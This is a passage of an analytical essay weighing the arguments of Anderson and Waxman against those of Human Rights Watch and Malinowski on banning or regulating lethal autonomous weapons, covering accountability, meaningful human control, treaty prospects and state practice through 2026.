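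Human Rights Watch accepted that responsibility could attach "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon, so the disagreement is about whether that is enough. It often won't be, because few courts can hear a claim against a state without its consent, and victims may have no government willing to press one. But human commanders are also hard to try because, as Human Rights Watch noted, proving command responsibility typically requires a state to cooperate and hand over internal military evidence.

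The gap is also narrower than Human Rights Watch suggested. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter generally commits no war crime, so when a machine makes a similar mistake, no one escapes a punishment that a soldier would have faced. A court could treat the robot as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it. Human Rights Watch considered this approach but argued that the operator would be unlikely to have foreseen civilian deaths.

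A commander's criminal liability for an autonomous weapon's mistakes depends on what tests of the weapon showed. A commander who knows that it mistakes one civilian in 20 for a target, and sends it into a crowded town, can foresee that it will attack civilians. International courts differ on how much more a prosecutor must prove. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

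The hardest case is a failure that nobody had good reason to expect. Several programmers, a manufacturer and an operator may each have been slightly careless, or not careless at all, and each can blame the others. Criminal law handles such cases badly. Anderson and Waxman's appeal to reduced harm does not resolve this problem, because the reduction may depend on accountability. An army that faces no consequences for its machines' mistakes has less reason to buy machines that make fewer of them.

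### When war costs less

When Human Rights Watch (2012) launched *Losing Humanity*, it warned that replacing troops with machines "could make going to war easier" and shift the burden of conflict onto civilians. Anderson and Waxman replied that withholding a weapon that protects soldiers or civilians, for fear that leaders will overuse it, amounts to holding those people hostage, because it leaves them in danger to pressure politicians. They added that the objection applied equally to high-altitude bombing and other ways of attacking from a safe distance, and that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities.

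Anderson had already developed a more abstract reply in his work on drones. It depends on the distinction between *jus in bello*, the rules on how sides fight, and *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when they may go to war. *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum* (Anderson 2011), a conference draft, takes up the complaint, as a law student had put it to him, that drones reduce the disincentive to use force "below its efficient level". Another student, shaking with anger, asked how anyone could treat the danger to soldiers as an amount to turn up or down.

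Anderson starts by assuming that drones spare more civilians than the alternatives, which he believed but admitted he had no firm evidence for. Calling the resulting level of force inefficient implies that some other level would be efficient, and finding that level would require a common measure of both sides' gains and losses. Less harm to civilians is better whoever wins, so it makes sense to call a way of fighting more efficient in that respect. But victory is a gain for one side and a loss for the other, and the two disagree about whether the reasons for fighting are good. Anderson concluded that there is no neutral "right amount" of war, and that the proper test is whether each use of force has a just cause. He summed this up as a difference between "easier" and "too easy" in the published chapter, *Efficiency in Bello and Ad Bellum* (2012).

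The best answer accepts his test. Some leaders start wars without a just cause, and the prospect of losing soldiers deters some of them. If a weapon removes that deterrent, unjust wars become more common, and anyone can object to that without knowing the ideal number of wars. Similarly, one can say a country has too many wrongful convictions without knowing how many trials it should hold.

Anderson's draft also contains part of the critics' case. He wrote that an idealised version of the drone would surely have altered President Obama's calculations before the 2011 intervention in Libya, and that most people would say it should have. He had a humanitarian war in mind, but making force easier to use would also help a leader with a worse cause. Elsewhere in the draft, he doubted that such incentives matter much compared with the other considerations in deciding whether to use force.

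The hostage argument has a similar weakness. It covers people already in danger but leaves out those who would be in danger only if a war began. When nobody attacks a country because the expected losses look too high, its civilians benefit from the restraint rather than being its hostages. The argument is therefore much stronger against denying protective equipment to troops during a war than against deciding not to develop a weapon.

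Anderson thought that drones might replace large wars with many small operations, though he conceded that these could also backfire and lead to bigger ones. He called this an empirical question. The answer depends on how many interventions leaders launch as well as how many civilians each one kills. If, to use an example that is not Anderson's, ten interventions kill 100 civilians each, the total is 1,000. A weapon that halves the deaths in each intervention reduces that total only if leaders launch fewer than 20.

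The saving in each operation may not last either. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, the political philosopher Walzer (2016) argued that because drones carry little military or political risk, governments are tempted to use them more often and to loosen the rules for using them. In his view the United States had done so, by presidential decision and without public debate. But according to *The legal and ethical implications of drone warfare*, an article about the American programme, the Obama administration's claim to a right of anticipatory self-defence was more novel than the technology. That fits Anderson and Waxman's view that law, politics and diplomacy affect the amount of war far more than the available weapons do. The two works on drones concern aircraft with human operators, so they are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

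### Meaningful human control

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want a legal requirement of "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British advocacy group Article 36 called for it in 2013, and it became a major theme the next year, when states discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2015 Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Its *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists an April 2016 report devoted to the concept.

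Anderson and Waxman thought the phrase was attractive mainly because everyone could interpret it differently. The United States would say that its weapons already had enough human control, while campaigners would say that no truly autonomous weapon could have it. Some militarily advanced states would urge the rule on their rivals while secretly developing autonomous weapons themselves. In 2014, Anderson and Waxman had also warned, with Reisner, that enforcement would be very hard, since an army that can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one.

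The charge of vagueness is fair but not decisive. The law already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and the Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate" human judgment. States could also spell out what control means by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended such limits in 2021. They would make a commander's judgment before launch more likely to still be valid when the weapon fires. Enforcement would remain a problem, because outsiders would still struggle to check how an army had set its weapons.

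Anderson and Waxman's deeper objection was that the control requirement conflicts with the structure of the law. They argued that necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity all concern the effects of fighting, while the control requirement would require a particular way of fighting even where a machine acting alone would do less harm. Wittes had raised the same possibility in 2012, when he asked whether a missile defence system such as Iron Dome might protect civilians better without human supervision.

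The law regulates how people make decisions as well as the effects of those decisions. Anderson and Waxman themselves say that it judges commanders on the information they had at the time, not with hindsight. Someone has to understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough to take precautions, and that knowledge also makes it possible to hold that person responsible. Defenders of human control can therefore argue that it is a way both to comply with the law and to enforce it.

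This argument fails where human involvement makes the results worse, as it might in missile defence. Its proponents would then have to appeal to dignity, which is hardly at stake when the target is a rocket. Their case is much stronger for weapons that select people as targets.

Anderson and Waxman proposed that the rules should favor neither humans nor machines in advance. That is hard to reconcile with their concession about dignity earlier in the same chapter. If a machine's decision to kill takes something from the victim that a human's decision does not, a human should decide whenever the two would perform equally well.

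## Whether a ban would work, and the alternative

A person can accept every moral objection to autonomous weapons and still doubt that a treaty would keep them off the battlefield. Anderson and Waxman thought a ban would fail in practice, and that pursuing one could lead to civilian deaths. Malinowski answered them and Wittes in a series of posts on Lawfare in the winter of 2012–13. Later events have tested claims on both sides.

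### Drawing a line through gradual change

Armies add automation one function at a time, so Anderson and Waxman expected no "determinate, ascertainable break-point" at which a weapon stops being human-controlled. In 2013 they went further, writing that agreement on what counts as a prohibited weapon "will be unattainable".

*Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Anderson and Waxman 2012) contains Malinowski's full reply. He wrote that gradual change does not stop anyone from seeing the difference between a human making a life-or-death decision and a machine making it. In the January post that Wittes published, he put the rule more simply as no lethal force without a "man in the loop".

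A rule that a human must approve every attack is clearer than what Human Rights Watch had proposed. *Losing Humanity* would have allowed some weapons that a human merely supervises, and it acknowledged that deciding where to draw the line would take further study. Wittes (2012) quoted that passage in reply to Malinowski in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Requiring human approval avoids that problem but needs exceptions. Malinowski made one for weapons that fire at unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. Tanks are a harder case because, as Anderson and colleagues pointed out, the weapon would be aiming at a vehicle with people inside. Negotiators could decide that case either way, so it makes a treaty harder to draft but not impossible.

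In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That counts against "unattainable", although the text was only a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Anderson and Waxman had always accepted that the weapons are easy to define in the abstract. They expected difficulty in deciding whether a particular operator's role is large enough to count, and a definition cannot settle that without evidence of how an army uses the weapon.

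Getting that evidence is the bigger difficulty, because an army could secretly reprogram a supervised weapon to act alone. The closest Malinowski came to answering this was to cite the ban on blinding lasers. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had deployed the weapons, even though lasers have many acceptable civilian uses. Anderson and colleagues noted that the ban is narrow, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. But the narrow wording also helps Malinowski, because it shows that diplomats can forbid one purpose without banning the underlying technology.

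The precedent is weaker on enforcement, because a doctor can examine a soldier blinded by a laser, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot. The reprogramming problem also affects Anderson and Waxman's own proposals, since their hard rule against firing near people is a software setting that outsiders would find just as difficult to check.

### Which states would comply

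Anderson and Waxman observed that when a weapon gives one side a large advantage, others usually adopt it. Early prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft gradually gave way to rules about how to use them. The ban on poison gas has mostly held, and they acknowledged that many people consider the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines a success, but they called it "very much the exception rather than the rule".

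Anderson and his colleagues expected a ban on autonomous weapons to attract states that had little interest in building them. When Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, proposed a moratorium in 2013, they replied in Lawfare that it would have the same problem and that the actors they worried about most would not abide by it. They added that a ban would give a clear advantage to states that stayed outside it or cheated.

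The landmine treaty's later history offers evidence for both sides. The treaty changed what many armies did even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But in 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, moved to leave because they thought they might need mines against an invasion.

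Malinowski thought the alternative had a worse compliance problem than a ban. Russian and Chinese generals would not exchange advice with NATO on how to program the law into weapons, he wrote, and other countries would not voluntarily copy American restraints that Washington could drop at any time. Anderson and Waxman had predicted that the United States might one day face an effective weapon it considered unlawful and would not use. For Malinowski that was "the classic argument" for proposing a treaty, since a country gives up little by renouncing a weapon it has already ruled out. His reasoning works for unlawful weapons, but a ban would also cover autonomous weapons that the United States could use lawfully, and giving those up would put it at a disadvantage if rivals keep theirs.

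Another of his arguments is much less convincing now. He thought that for the foreseeable future only the major industrialised countries could mass-produce such weapons, and that even Russia and China generally respected binding rules on producing and exporting arms. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, many of them from commercial parts, and anyone who obtains targeting software can copy it. Anderson and Waxman were more accurate when they predicted that the technology would eventually reach "unsophisticated powers and possibly non-state actors".

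### Assad and the soldiers who refuse

Malinowski considered the capacity to refuse orders perhaps the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers. Even a dictator who fears no court has to worry that his troops will rebel or fail to do their duty. Robots that hunted down protest leaders would give him "an army that would never refuse an order".

Anderson and Waxman answered with the example of Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. The US government was warning him at the time not to use his chemical weapons against rebels. They doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention or his commanders' consciences were holding him back, and they noted that he did not need robots to kill civilians. They wrote that only "a strong combination of power and principles" would stop him, though they allowed that international law probably helped to justify action against him.

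It did not stop him. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. The United States then threatened air strikes and reached an agreement with Russia. Syria joined the convention in September and later gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which other countries destroyed under international supervision.

Anderson and Waxman complained that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not kept Assad from acquiring chemical weapons, but Syria had not joined it and was not bound by it. Once Syria joined, the convention provided inspectors and a legal duty to declare and destroy the whole stockpile. Air strikes could not have provided either. Chemical attacks continued, however, and international investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack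 on Douma in 2018. Anderson and Waxman were right that a treaty alone does not restrain a ruler like Assad, but they underestimated what it could add to a threat of force.

Their example also doesn't address Malinowski's point about soldiers. A small, loyal unit can fire chemical rockets, but controlling a hostile country takes tens of thousands of troops. Many of Assad's soldiers deserted after 2011, and in late 2024 his army stopped fighting and he fled.

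Malinowski's own rule would not preserve this check, because it would let a dictator keep remote-controlled drones, and a few loyal operators could do the work of many reluctant soldiers. Banning autonomy would at most slow the change.

### Keeping a human in a jammed loop

Anderson and Waxman's last objection was that a ban on development could prevent gains for civilians without anyone knowing what had been lost. Malinowski agreed that robots offer such gains. For example, they can get close to a target to make sure it is lawful, and they can combine information quickly. But he argued that remotely controlled weapons offer the same gains. He asked why anyone would not want a human to check once a machine has found a target and estimated the harm.

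Wittes replied by describing two hypothetical weapons. One is a tiny robot that hovers near a terrorist leader whom humans have already selected, and strikes in the split second when his family is far enough away. The other is a missile that steers into the ground if it calculates a higher risk to civilians than its operators accepted. In both cases a human has chosen the target and approved the attack, and the machine only picks the moment or calls it off. A treaty could require a human decision to attack and still permit both weapons. Wittes's examples are a good reason not to ban development as broadly as *Losing Humanity* proposed, but they are a weak objection to Malinowski's narrower rule.

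Jamming is a bigger problem for Malinowski's argument, which assumes that the human can always communicate with the weapon. He even suggested that an unmanned submarine could signal for approval before launching a torpedo, although radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Anderson and Waxman had foreseen that jamming would push armies towards robots that can act without a communications link.

Something close to this has happened in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer small attack drones. Some drones now carry software that takes over near the end of the flight. The pilot picks a vehicle on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the signal is lost. Under the Pentagon's definitions such a drone is only semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical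 fibre, which jammers cannot affect. So jamming does not force an army to let the machine select the target.

It does create pressure in that direction. A drone that loses its signal before the pilot has found anything to attack is useless unless it can search by itself. Locking on can also endanger civilians, since nobody can call off the attack if someone walks up to the vehicle after the signal is lost.

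How widely armies have deployed autonomous weapons is uncertain. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, described a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and other conflicts. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was more cautious: activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances, but there has been no widespread rollout. The accounts may differ partly because people often call drones with a human pilot "autonomous".

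### National rules first, a treaty later

In place of a ban, Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to work out standards for its own weapons and then persuade others to adopt them. Lawyers would join engineers at the start of research. If the lawyers waited for a finished design, the government would already have spent so much that their review could become "a matter of justification at the back end".

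The government would publish its legal principles and review procedures. It would keep most test results secret but share them with military allies, and the resulting standards might eventually govern exports. Advocacy groups and the Red Cross would press states to be more open.

Anderson and Waxman pointed to the *Tallinn Manual* for guidance on the details of their plan. In this non-binding manual, experts commissioned by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Anderson and Waxman admitted that their plan risked "papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties", above all the habit of secrecy in defence ministries.

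With Reisner in 2014, they arranged these ideas in three tiers, which were to advance in parallel:

- **International:** An agreed instrument would confirm that existing law covers autonomous weapons and requires legal review of them. It could also set out what commanders must find out before using one, and might require an override or a minimum standard for sensors.
- **National:** Each state would write its own rules on the same matters and publish its general policy, as the Pentagon had done in 2012.
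- **Industry and armed forces:** Companies would get clear guidance on what they should and should not build, and militaries would write operating procedures. Both would also advise on the higher tiers, because often only they understand the technical problems.

Anderson's position on international regulation changed. In 2013 he and Waxman called ambitions for a treaty "regulating or prohibiting" autonomous weapons "misguided". A year later, Anderson and colleagues thought that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", though it might be no more than a manual that states endorsed. By 2017 Anderson and Waxman accepted that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

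Anderson and Waxman never supported a ban, and they still wanted a long period of "gestation" in which militaries compared practices informally. They warned that starting formal negotiations too early would lock states into rigid positions. Malinowski thought delay was the greater danger, because once armies and manufacturers depended on the weapons it would be very hard to turn back. Anderson and Waxman shared part of this worry and also wanted to act before designs became hard to change, but through legal reviews rather than a ban.

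### What states have done since

The United States has followed much of this plan at home. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it kept senior review for the most sensitive weapons, set up a working group to support that review, and incorporated its ethical principles for AI. It also exempted more weapons from senior review, adding supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships against objects such as missiles. Later that year it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. National rules of the kind Anderson favoured have therefore guided the expansion of autonomy more than they have limited it.

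Internationally, the closest match to the plan is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not binding, but its supporters commit to legal reviews, training, realistic testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not, as Malinowski would have predicted.

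Russia and China did join a consensus in 2019, when the CCW's members adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states must determine whether new weapons are lawful. The principles are non-binding, but they contain the minimum that Anderson and colleagues had proposed for an international instrument. Anderson and Waxman had also written that the law already had enough general principles and really needed specific, technical standards, which the 11 principles do not provide.

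Under the third tier of the 2014 plan, companies would advise on standards and then follow them, but the plan did not cover what should happen when a company wanted stricter limits than its government. This became a problem in 2026, when the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

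Attempts at a treaty have gone no better. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations to begin by 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them at the CCW's review conference in November. The conference instead agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord.

Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributed the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that American opposition had also helped weaken the agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

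This is roughly what Anderson and Waxman predicted, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. They expected formal negotiations to harden states' positions, yet the positions hardened without any such negotiations. The United States was also one of the countries resisting, so the outcome depended partly on a choice it could have made differently.

Most governments want to go further. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. By 2025 the United States was voting against as well. Support remained broad in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found.

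Current proposals are also narrower than the one Anderson attacked. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and restricting the rest. In August 2026 its president called for a binding instrument, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The ICRC (2026) followed within days with a working paper on what such an instrument should contain, and in November its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. By 2025 Human Rights Watch was also asking for a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate others.

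A treaty of this kind would not cover missile defences, so one of Anderson's better objections would not apply. It would still have to work without the consent of Russia and the United States, at least at first. Supporters could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as the states that banned landmines did in 1997. They could probably finish a treaty that way, but it would initially bind mostly the countries that Anderson and Waxman worried about least.
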